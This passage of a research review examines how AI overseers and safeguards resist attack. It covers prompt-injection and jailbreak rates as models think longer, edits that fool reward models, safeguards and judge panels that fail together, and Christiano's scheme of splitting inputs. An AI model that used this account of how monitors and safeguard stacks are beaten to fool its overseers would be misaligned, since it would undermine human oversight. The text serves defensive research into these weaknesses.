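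In one set of tests, the models had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text controlled by the attacker. The attacker tried to make them answer 42, or give the right answer plus one. Attackers who put in more effort succeeded more often, but for any fixed amount of effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the models spent longer thinking. The same happened in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page that the models had to read.

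Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five thinking levels it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to make it break a content policy at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between all took about 16 attempts, so the improvement wasn't steady. When the testers reused attacks that had worked at other levels, 36% succeeded at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

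The study also found several cases in which thinking longer didn't help:

- **Ambiguous rules.** An automated attacker could reword a request for harmful information until answering no longer clearly broke the rules. It succeeded within a few attempts at every thinking level.
- **Attacks on the thinking itself.** Some inputs made the models think less than usual, which left them easier to fool. This worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
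- **Unproductive thinking.** At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in typical cases. The model seemed to get stuck in loops.
- **Altered pictures.** More thinking reduced the success rate of one set of image attacks on a version of o1 only from 46% to 39%, according to McDonald and colleagues.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute the models' failures under ambiguous rules to a mismatch between the automatic grader and the models' policies. As with the corrected contract summary, some of the attacks counted as successful may not have been real attacks. But ambiguity is a bigger problem for overseers than this suggests, because whether an argument is sound is seldom as clear as whether 66 × 53 is 3,498. The results show that models apply clear rules more reliably when given more time, but not that more time helps when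 the rules are vague.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same in 12 smaller open models. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored instructions planted in its input about 35% of the time when it could write 100 tokens of reasoning, and about 75% with 16,000. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to their prompts, which told the models not to follow any other instructions. When they could reason for longer, the models were better at noticing and obeying that rule.

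Longer reasoning also creates a risk if anyone else can act on it. If each token has at least a probability *p* of containing something the attacker wants, the chance that a chain of *L* tokens contains it somewhere is at least

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

With *p* at 0.01%, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they checked the reasoning instead of the final answer. One model's reasoning stayed clean in about 90% of cases at 100 tokens, but in fewer than 20% at 16,000. This could matter for a group whose members read one another's reasoning, because one member might reject an attack and still pass it on.

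McDonald and colleagues argue that thinking did so little against altered pictures because a model can follow an instruction to resist an attack only if it still understands the input. They told three models to ignore any text in a picture, then altered the picture to make the models repeat that text. The instruction did not protect a model without adversarial training, and the attack succeeded within 300 steps. It barely helped a model with a little adversarial training. For the most robust model, the instruction made the attacker's text much harder to produce, raising the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. On this account, thinking adds to robustness that a model already has.

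An argument in plain language is easy to understand, so this obstacle shouldn't affect an overseer much. But judging an argument is harder than ignoring a planted instruction, because the overseer has to engage with the argument. Extra reasoning time could help it find the flaw or lead it closer to the attacker's conclusion. More reasoning can make answers worse even when nobody is attacking. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks designed to show this effect. Models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3 became less accurate on these tasks the longer they reasoned, though they stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests.

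The models that FAR.AI found hardest to break in 2026 are far more capable than o1. But their developers had also improved training and monitoring, so FAR.AI's results can't show how much of the gain in robustness came from reasoning.

### Do larger or better-trained models resist more?

Model size alone helps much less than thinking time did in these tests. Howe and colleagues found only modest gains from increasing size, and Zaremba and colleagues cite another team's finding that models trained with more computing power did worse on jailbreak tests. A larger model understands more of what an attacker asks for and is better able to provide it.

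Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of his scheme, have disagreed about whether making networks larger and training them adversarially would be enough to make them robust to attack. Yudkowsky expected trained networks to keep odd flaws that a powerful intelligence could find, and thought no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most pictures correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. One of the largest tests on images gives each of them some support. A network with about a billion parameters, trained adversarially on about five billion examples, correctly classified 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 71% of attacked ones at a bound of 4/255. Zaremba and colleagues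 report that this improved on earlier work by more than ten percentage points, but the network was still clearly less accurate on attacked pictures than on ordinary ones.

The most relevant experiment on text tested reward models. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) started with answers that people had rejected and edited them until the reward model scored them above the preferred answer. The search tried up to 256 versions at each of up to 512 steps. The researchers then retrained the three-billion-parameter model on a mixture of attacks.

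| Kind of edit | Success before retraining | Success after retraining | Average steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and repeated, deleted or swapped words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 → 276 |
| Token swaps chosen with gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 → 272 |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 → 83 |

The averages count a failed attack as 512 steps. Retraining made all three attacks harder, which is progress by Christiano's measure, but it helped least against the edits that read most naturally. These edits were also the most successful before retraining, and the attacker didn't need access to the model's internals to make them.

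Some of the successes may not be real attacks. Tamber and colleagues counted a success whenever an edited answer scored higher than the preferred one, but a search through plausible words could sometimes replace a wrong fact with the right one. The higher score would then be correct. No one re-judged the edited answers for these figures, so the 97.0% is probably an upper estimate.

Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another. For a reranker, a model that sorts search results, training on typing errors cut the success rate of typing-error attacks from 94.2% to 75.6%. But it slightly raised the share of unrelated inserted sentences that improved a passage's score, from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on inserted sentences cut that share to 0.2% but did nothing to stop the other attacks. The repairs to Go-playing programs had the same limitation.

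The retrained reward models improved the systems trained on them. Tamber and colleagues trained two versions of an eight-billion-parameter model, one on the scores of an ordinary reward model and the other on the scores of a retrained one. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the two versions' answers. At one training setting, it preferred the version trained with the retrained reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the other in 42.6%, and called the rest ties. The gain is small, and Gemini may share some of the reward models' weaknesses.

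### How easily should an argument change a verdict?

None of these tests presents a reward model with a well-argued case for a false conclusion. Legal questions come closer, because judges hear advocates whose job is to persuade them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how far an advocate's skill affects whether a leading model accepts a legal argument, and separates the effects of the argument's legal content and its style. The study starts from the premise that a judge must be open to persuasion to give the parties a hearing, but not so easily persuaded that the better advocate decides the outcome.

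How often a judge changes its verdict therefore can't show how secure it is. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 cases right before reading any arguments. Good arguments for the right answer correct 15 of its 20 mistakes, and good arguments for the wrong answer overturn 10 of its 80 correct verdicts, so it ends with 85 right. A more stubborn judge that also starts with 80 right corrects 5 mistakes and loses 2 correct verdicts, so it ends with 83. The persuadable judge does better when both sides argue, but if only an attacker argues, it falls to 70 while the stubborn judge falls only to 78.

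During training, an overseer often reads arguments only from the system it is judging, so its situation is closer to the case where only the attacker presents arguments. It could disregard arguments it can't check, but it would then lose much of the benefit of reading arguments.

Many legal questions also have no agreed answer to test a judge against. An alternative is to check whether arguments sway models the same way they sway people, as the persuadability study does. This comparison can reveal arguments that sway only models, but it can't reveal a misleading argument that sways both, because the model's verdict would then match the human one.

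## Do several language overseers reading the same input fail together?

An argument that misleads one overseer might not mislead another. Developers could therefore show the argument for an answer to several overseers and approve the answer only if all or most of them accept it. How much security this adds depends on how often co-failure happens, which is when two members of a group are wrong on the same input.

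### What a second overseer adds

Suppose one overseer wrongly approves a share *p*₁ of bad inputs and another wrongly approves a share *p*₂. If a bad input succeeds only when both approve it, the share that succeeds is exactly

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two overseers' failures. It is 0 if they fail independently, and it can reach 1 only if they fail on exactly the same inputs.

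If each overseer fails on 20% of bad inputs and they fail independently, both fail on 4%. If their failures have a correlation of 0.62, both fail on about 14%. The second overseer then catches only about 30% of the bad inputs that get past the first, instead of 80%.

An attacker who tries bad inputs at random needs five attempts on average to fool one of these overseers. Fooling two at once takes 25 attempts if they fail independently, but only about seven if their failures have a correlation of 0.62. Each extra independent overseer would multiply the number of attempts by five, the kind of growth that security amplification needs, while a strongly correlated one would add little.

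These figures also hold only if the attacker is limited to guessing. The image attacks in He et al. searched for changes that fooled every detector at once, and an attacker on text can do the same. The correlation between the overseers' failures also depends on which inputs the attacker chooses, so it isn't a fixed property of the overseers.

### Seven safeguards under attack

The figure of 0.62 comes from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), the closest counterpart in language to the 2017 image study. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a language model and attacked them singly, in pairs and all together. Gleave's argument that stacked defences favour the defender depends on those defences failing on different inputs. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, people who recommend stacking had never measured whether this was true of any pair of language-model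 safeguards.

They think one reason is that three different quantities are easy to confuse:

- whether the same harmful requests can get past each safeguard when the attacker writes a new prompt for each one
- whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what the formula requires
- how often an attacker succeeds against the whole stack running as one system, which is what a developer most needs to know

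Counting shared failures by request, counting them by prompt, and attacking the whole stack measure different things, so none can stand in for another. Suppose an attacker can get a request past safeguard A with one wording and past safeguard B with another, but each safeguard blocks the wording that gets past the other. A and B fail together if failures are counted by request, but not if they are counted by prompt. Neither count shows whether some other wording would get past both, and an attacker facing the whole stack would look for one. Some safeguards also change the prompt or the model's instructions, so later safeguards may behave differently in the stack than they do alone.

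The main target was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model because they could test whether safeguards fail together only if the safeguards sometimes failed. They repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, another 2023 model that refuses more readily. In the main attack, an automated search added stock sentences to each of 100 harmful requests. In another, a language model reworded the request after reading the target's replies. Both attacks adapted to the safeguard they faced. The table gives the share of attempts on Vicuna that produced a harmful answer.

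| Safeguard | How it works | Main attack | Rewording attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts with passages that the target model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly check | Blocks prompts with unusual surface statistics, without using a model | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in the target's internal activity, midway through the network | 73% | 21% |
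| Early-layer probe | Does the same near the start of the network | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal prompt | Gives the target a standing instruction that makes it readier to refuse | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs the target on several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Uses a separate model with eight billion parameters to classify the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% |

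If an attack tends to succeed on the same requests every time, two safeguards might seem to share a weakness even if they don't. To measure this overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the main attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguard and compared which requests succeeded, finding an average correlation of 0.620 between runs. They matched the runs by request, and the prompts may have differed, so using this figure in the formula above only illustrates the size of the effect.

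Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest was only 0.026 above the level with no safeguard, which itself varied by 0.094 depending on which runs were compared. The experiment therefore gave no sign that any two of these safeguards shared a weakness beyond what the attack and the requests explained.

The safeguards' failures are still correlated. Vicuna complies with some requests much more readily than with others, and this variation accounted for 71% of the correlation between safeguards. On Llama-2 it accounted for 34%. An attacker can get past all the safeguards even if they don't share an internal flaw, as long as some requests are easy to get past each of them.

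#### Correlations that mislead

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. The results for the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked a single prompt, so both also correlated perfectly with the results for no safeguard. Two more safeguards blocked so few prompts that they made almost no difference. A high correlation can therefore mean that two safeguards are doing nothing, and running the same prompts without a safeguard shows whether this is the case.

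Low correlations can mislead too, because two overseers' failures can't be highly correlated if one fails much more often than the other. If one safeguard fails 3% of the time and another fails 74% of the time, their correlation can't exceed about 0.10, even if the weaker one fails every time the stronger one does. The guard model's correlations with the other six safeguards, counted by request, were between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values don't necessarily mean that it fails independently of the others.

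#### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the safeguards together, under a rule that any one of them could block a prompt. In one version they left out the guard model because it did nearly all the blocking. If the other six safeguards failed independently, 14% of attacks would succeed, which is the product of their separate failure rates. A better estimate is 47%, the share of requests on which all six had failed when attacked separately. In the joint attack 57% succeeded, not much below the 65% for the best of the six alone. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

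The stack with the guard model included let through about 2% of attacks and the guard model alone let through 3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On Llama-2, the six-member stack let through 6.3%, although the separate tests had suggested 1.3%. None of 300 attacks got past all seven safeguards on that model, but only 14.7% of attacks succeeded against Llama-2 with no safeguard.

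The full stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, including many that no single safeguard had caused Vicuna to refuse. Vicuna alone refused 8%. A group of overseers that must all approve an answer has the same problem, since each new member can reject good answers as well as bad ones.

#### Strength depends on the attack

The guard model's failure rate rose from 3% under the main attack to 19% under the rewording attack, which tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. The smaller search probably explains why the rewording attack did worse against every other safeguard, but it can't explain why that attack did better against the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard model flagged the stock sentences as signs of an attack but classified the reworded requests as harmless. The refusal prompt gave no protection against the main attack but did best against the rewording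 attack, letting through 7%. Testing only one attack would therefore have led a developer to keep the wrong safeguard for the other.

Defences that look strong against a fixed set of attacks have often failed once attackers optimised against them. The middle-layer probe, for example, blocked 89% of the harmful requests in their plain form but none of the prompts from the main attack on Vicuna.

The study's two targets have only seven billion parameters each, and every attack was a single prompt rather than a conversation. An automatic grader labelled which attacks had succeeded, and its labels changed 4.7% of the time when it graded the same text twice. One of the researchers relabelled the most doubtful answers by hand, which lowered the 0.620 to 0.594 but did not change the conclusion. A more serious limit is that the method works only when safeguards fail often, so it can reveal little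 about strong ones.

The comparison with overseers is also loose because the guard model is the only one of the seven that reads a text and judges its meaning. The study therefore can't show how two such models would fail together. Researchers have measured this for language models that act as judges, but mostly without an attacker.

### Abler models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 language models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%, though this is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. More accurate models also agreed on more of their mistakes, even after accounting for models that came from the same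 company.

An overseer that would have made a mistake itself is likely to mark that mistake as correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure is more careful because it corrects for chance agreement. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so simple agreement exaggerates how alike accurate models are.

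They also asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% from a larger Llama model, even though the small model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. This bias could be especially strong in iterated amplification, where distillation makes the model resemble its judges.

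Models' forecasting errors seem even more strongly correlated, but the correlation is hard to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who gave unrelated probabilities close to 50% would also have highly correlated errors, because both would be about 0.5 too low whenever an event happened and about 0.5 too high whenever it didn't. The study also didn't compare strong models with weak ones, so it can't show whether more capable models make more similar errors.

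The best evidence on recent models comes from a task close to an overseer's. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. They summarised each panel by how many independent judges it was worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ̄, this effective number is

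*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ̄)

The table gives their results on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The three leading models in the second row are GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
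| Three leading models from different companies | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Each of the three leading models was wrong on about 8% of pairs. If they failed independently, any two would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.56, the formula for two overseers gives 4.8%, more than seven times the independent rate. Hossain and colleagues measured 7.7 times the independent rate.

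Mistakes in the trusted labels could explain part of the correlation between judges' errors, since one wrong label makes every accurate judge look mistaken at once. Deliberately flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation for ten open judges, but those judges were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs. A few bad labels could matter much more for judges that are wrong on only 8%, because they make few real errors. On a separate set of safety questions, however, the three leading models were right only 71% of the time and their correlation was still 0.60, so the result doesn't depend on their making very few errors.

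The cause is unknown. The leading models have had a lot of preference training, but that doesn't seem to be a sufficient cause. When Hossain and colleagues gave three small open models this training, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

#### Is a weaker judge a better second opinion?

Mistakes by leading models and by small open models had a correlation of only about 0.07, which might suggest pairing a strong judge with a weak one. Suppose the strong judge is wrong on 8% of pairs and the weak one on 34%. At a correlation of 0.07, the formula for two overseers gives about 3.6% of pairs on which both are wrong. For two strong judges with a correlation of 0.56, it gives 4.8%, so the weak judge is slightly better than a second strong one at catching the first judge's mistakes.

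But the weak judge also disagrees with the strong one on about 30% of pairs where the strong one is right, compared with only about 3% for a second strong judge. The weak judge is therefore useful mainly if someone can investigate all those disagreements. A plain vote involves no such investigation, and in the table the eleven-member panel had the highest effective number but was less accurate than the three leading models. On the safety questions, however, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three leading models.

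### Do committees of judges help?

Adding more judges eventually stops helping if their errors are correlated. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that each judge's chance of error depends partly on something all the judges share, such as the difficulty of the question, and partly on chance. A large committee averages out the chance part but not the shared part. If each judge is right with probability α, even the best way of combining unlimited judges still gives a wrong answer with probability

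Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judges' hidden tendencies to err, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations on the bell curve into a probability. If each judge is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5, adding more judges lowers the error rate from 20% towards a limit of about 12%.

Real panels approach their limit after only a few judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. By the effective-number formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and five of them would have been equivalent to 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would have been expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's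 unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous answers from independent judges would almost always have been right.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through correlated errors, even with access to the correct answers. A panel still has a practical advantage because nobody has to know beforehand which judge is best.

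Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the lost accuracy in this study, compared with the 71% that Alotaibi and Ahmed attributed to it, but the two studies defined difficulty differently. Kohli called an item difficult if people disagreed about it, while Alotaibi and Ahmed called a request difficult if the attack rarely succeeded on the unprotected model. An item that is easy for people but hard for language models would count as easy in Kohli's study. Both results can be right if models share many difficulties that people don't have. In that case, adding a person to a panel of models may help more than adding another model.

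#### When the inputs come from attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four specialised safety judges on answers that other models gave when attacked, and compared the judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. The average of the four judges' scores had no clear relationship with the human ratings. On several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When three judges were wrong about an answer, the fourth was usually wrong as well. One judge, for example, was right 59% of the time overall but only 30% of the time when the other three were wrong.

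These accuracy figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many obvious refusals that any judge would get right. But training selects answers by their scores in much the same way. One attack in the study generated up to 10,000 answers per request and kept those that a judge rated most harmful. The attack wasn't designed to fool the judge, but choosing answers by the judge's score also collected the judge's mistakes. In one comparison it seemed to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for those mistakes.

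Committees do somewhat better at detecting attacks in incoming prompts, a task that Le, Goh and Tang (2026) studied in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*. They tried every combination of two, three or four judges from a set of five on 929 prompts, 159 of them attacks. They scored each combination from 0 to 1, with missed attacks and false alarms both lowering the score. The best single judge scored 0.880, the best pair 0.896 and the best three 0.901. Only two of the ten groups of three beat the best pair they contained, and no group of four beat the best three it contained.

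How well a judge did alone was a poor guide to whether adding it would help. Adding an older, weaker Gemini model to one pair raised the score slightly, while adding a newer, stronger one lowered it. These differences are small, so some may be due to chance, and the attacks came from a fixed set that was not optimised against the combined judges.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that panels also improved consistency by up to 15%. A consistent judge doesn't change its preference when two answers swap places, and doesn't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Consistency makes a judge's scores less noisy, but even a perfectly consistent panel can approve the same false argument every time.

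*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for committees under attack. Committees of judges from different model families were fooled much less often than a single judge, and preliminary tests suggested that committees from one family gained less. However, the attack Maloyan describes searches for a way to change one judge's verdict, so the advantage may shrink if the attacker optimises against the whole committee.

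That gap matters because judges may share accidental mistakes to a different degree than they share weaknesses to deliberate attack. Two judges that seldom fail together could still, like the 2017 image detectors, share a weakness that a determined search would find. Judges could also make many of the same mistakes without sharing a weakness that an attacker can exploit, if those mistakes are on questions the attacker has no use for. The safeguard experiments are the closest available test of an attack on a whole group, and in them the group was weaker than separate tests of its members had suggested.

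## How could splitting an input make an overseer harder to attack?

In every group described so far, from the 2017 image detectors to the panels of language-model judges, each member received the whole input or a noisy copy of it. Decomposition gives each member only a piece of the input, or a question about a piece, so the text that would fool a member may never reach anyone in full. In the example of the ten Pauls, the argument might not turn any of them into a saboteur if each heard only a tenth of it.

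The drawback is that no member of the group sees the whole input. The group also depends on the rule it uses to split the input and combine the answers.

### One sentence under meta-execution

In meta-execution, Christiano's scheme for splitting an input, agents exchange messages made of text and pointers. Each pointer refers to another message or to an agent. A reader sees the pointer only as a label, such as [red], and has to follow it to see what it refers to. An agent can follow a pointer, create a new agent, ask an agent a question and read the reply, or finish by replying to the question it was asked. Its questions can include pointers it has never followed, so it can pass on information without reading it.

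Suppose the input is "Anna is not playing solitaire" and the group has to decide whether this is true. The table adapts Christiano's sketch of how agents might handle such a sentence.

| Agent | What it reads | What it passes on unread |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | "Is the sentence with the list of words [x] true?" | All five words |
| Five word agents | One word each | Nothing |
| Grammar agent | The word agents' answers to questions such as "Is your word a verb?" | All five words |
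| Sentence agent | "[a] has the property [b]" | Who [a] is and what [b] says |
| Negation agent | "Not having the property [c]" | What [c] says |
| Action agent | "Currently doing [d]" | What [d] is |

Only one agent reads "solitaire", and it doesn't know that the sentence is about Anna or contains a negation. The negation agent can ask whether [a] has the property [c] and reverse the reply. An agent still has to compare [d] with what Anna is really doing, but it only needs to find out whether two activities are the same. Even if reading "not playing solitaire" would make any agent fail, no agent reads the whole phrase.

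The agents might still write the phrase themselves, for example in a question to another agent. Christiano's defence is to have the agents vary their wording unpredictably. The attacker controls only the original input, so they would have to engineer a situation in which the agents were likely to write the phrase anyway, which should be much harder than typing it. In a long computation the phrase may still come up occasionally by chance, and Christiano would leave those cases to reliability amplification.

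Nobody can alter a message once an agent has written it. If agents could alter shared data, each would need to know how all the others meant to use it. With fixed messages, an agent only has to answer the question it receives accurately and helpfully. Each agent also has a budget of operations. The first might start with a billion, use one for each message it reads or sends, and give part of the rest to every agent it questions.

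Reading a thousand-word argument one word at a time would be far too slow. Christiano would split the argument in stages: a group would divide it into sentences and give each sentence to an agent. Each of these agents would itself be a group that divides its sentence into words.

Splitting sentences into words doesn't protect against a compelling argument, which persuades through its meaning, so the agents also have to split the evaluation. One agent might be asked "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" If it looks up what all three pointers refer to and trusts its intuition, the group is no safer than a single reader. Christiano believed that people can usually find a procedure at least slightly more abstract than this, and that they would trust it more than their direct intuition, but he considered this largely an empirical question.

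### Why simpler questions might be safer

Christiano later gave a more formal argument, which starts by assigning a complexity *k* to every query that someone could ask over a text channel. The simplest attack on one agent has complexity *k*ᴬ, and the foundational queries, which are too simple to split, have complexity *k*₀. He hopes *k*₀ is lower than *k*ᴬ, which would make every foundational query safe.

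Suppose that agents can also split any query above *k*₀ into strictly simpler ones. If the simplest attack on a single agent has complexity *k*ᴬ, a group of agents can split any query of that complexity into pieces too simple to be attacks. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than *k*ᴬ. Building a group out of such groups raises this minimum again, and repeating the process eventually makes attacks too complex for any attacker to produce.

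To define complexity, Christiano imagines someone asking him to pick a query at random, in any way that isn't malicious. He might type random characters or ask about something in his own life. Half the time, he would think of a random query and then pick one of the questions that come up in answering it. If µ(*Q*) is the probability that he ends up with the query *Q*, its complexity in bits is

*k*(*Q*) = −log₂ µ(*Q*)

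A query that turns up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that turns up once in 10³⁰ draws has about 100 bits.

A subquery can be simpler than its parent in the sense that other queries may also lead to it. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could come up in working out whether [a] caused the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Because [a] is a pointer that hides the event, someone who sees only the subquery can't easily guess the parent.

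Let *s* be the share of the parents' total probability that belongs to *Q*. The number of bits that *Q′* hides about its parent is then *h* = −log₂ *s*. Half of Christiano's draws pick a parent and then one of its *N* subqueries, so each parent passes on at least 1/(2*N*) of its own probability to *Q′*. It follows that

*k*(*Q′*) ≤ *k*(*Q*) + log₂(2*N*) − *h*

With 16 subqueries, log₂(2*N*) is log₂ 32, or 5. Each subquery *Q′* must therefore hide more than 5 bits about its parent *Q*, which means that *Q* accounts for less than 1/32 of the total probability of the parents that could have led to *Q′*. If there are 1,024 such parents, all equally likely, *Q′* hides 10 bits and is at least 5 bits simpler than *Q*. If *Q* is the only possible parent, *Q′* hides nothing, and the formula allows it to be up to 5 bits more complex than *Q*.

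These limits are cautious because Christiano might also think of a simple subquery directly. In practice, the inputs would also come from a varied source, which makes the parent harder to guess.

A steady drop of 5 bits per level would have the multiplying effect that security amplification requires. Any query less than 5 bits above the simplest attack on a member would split into safe pieces, so each round would make the simplest attack at least 32 times rarer among random queries. Without distillation, the amount of computation would be enormous. Getting from 100 bits down to 27 would take 15 levels, and with 16 pieces at every split, the bottom level would have about 10¹⁸ pieces.

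Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one. One problem is that µ describes what a well-meaning person might ask, whereas an attacker searches deliberately, as did the program that found KataGo's weakness to rings. An attacker can also look for unusual queries whose pieces reveal the parent, so it isn't enough for the 5-bit condition to hold for typical queries. Christiano thought a better analysis would need the links between subqueries and parents to be spread widely enough that no small set of subqueries comes mostly from a small set of parents.

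### How small must a piece be?

To judge whether the foundational queries are safe, Christiano estimated how many queries people could test. He imagined the overseer as a thoughtful AI researcher who had heard about every known danger. Ten people, each producing a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week, would produce about two million in a year. They could also generate queries in batches and concentrate on suspicious ones, and he guessed this would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. Testing the equivalent of 10⁸ random queries therefore seemed easy to him.

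He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful overseer, and he thought the overseer could probably learn to resist any attack it did find. He felt fairly safe with 10⁸ possible queries (about 27 bits) and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), but didn't know where between them attacks would start to appear. At two million queries a year, testing all 10³⁰ would take 5 × 10²³ years.

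Random tests alone can only show that attacks are rare. If 10⁸ random queries include no attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10⁸ (at 95% confidence), and an attacker would look for those rare attacks. A fixed list offers more protection because, if an overseer can read only the 10⁸ inputs on the list and testers have correctly checked every one, the attacker has no bad input to choose.

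William Saunders, who wrote an explanation of Christiano's approach, calls this a low-bandwidth overseer. The limit covers replies from other agents as well as the original input, and anything not on the list has to stay behind a pointer. A high-bandwidth overseer, by contrast, can read as much of the input as it has time for, which might be anything from 15 minutes to a day. Saunders worked out roughly how much a low-bandwidth overseer could read at once:

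| Kind of input | With about 10⁸ possible inputs | With about 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

A list limited to typical English could hold longer passages, because each word is partly predictable from the others. But a list with room for ten-word sentences would have to leave out nearly all unusual wordings, including many that an honest writer might need. Six pixels are less than 1% of an MNIST digit, so an overseer of this kind would see only a tiny part of an attack spread across a whole picture.

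Since the list is finite, someone could record a person's reply to every input on it and replace the person with the table of replies. By Saunders's test, anyone who doubts that many copies of a fixed table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. Christiano hopes that enough copies could reason at any level of sophistication, because the simple questions would form a small core from which all other reasoning could grow. If amplification works at all, he saw about a 50% chance that it would use a core people understand and a 50% chance that it would use a messier one learned from human examples.

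Saunders warned against assuming that one kind of overseer has the other's advantages. A high-bandwidth overseer can use common sense, and developers could already build some version of it, but if one copy accepts a bad argument, it can pass the argument on to the rest. A low-bandwidth overseer should be much harder to mislead, but people would have to work out in advance how to break reasoning into tiny steps. Saunders thought Christiano's optimism was mainly about the low-bandwidth version, and this made Saunders more nervous about whether the approach would work. Christiano did think it might be possible to secure a high-bandwidth system another way, by training the final model against its worst failures.

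### Losing skills that need the whole input

Wei Dai objected that people have skills they can't break into steps. A translator who has learned from thousands of French sentences and their English versions may be unable to explain how she translates a new one. She reads it and a translation comes to mind. If no agent reads the whole sentence, the group can't use her skill.

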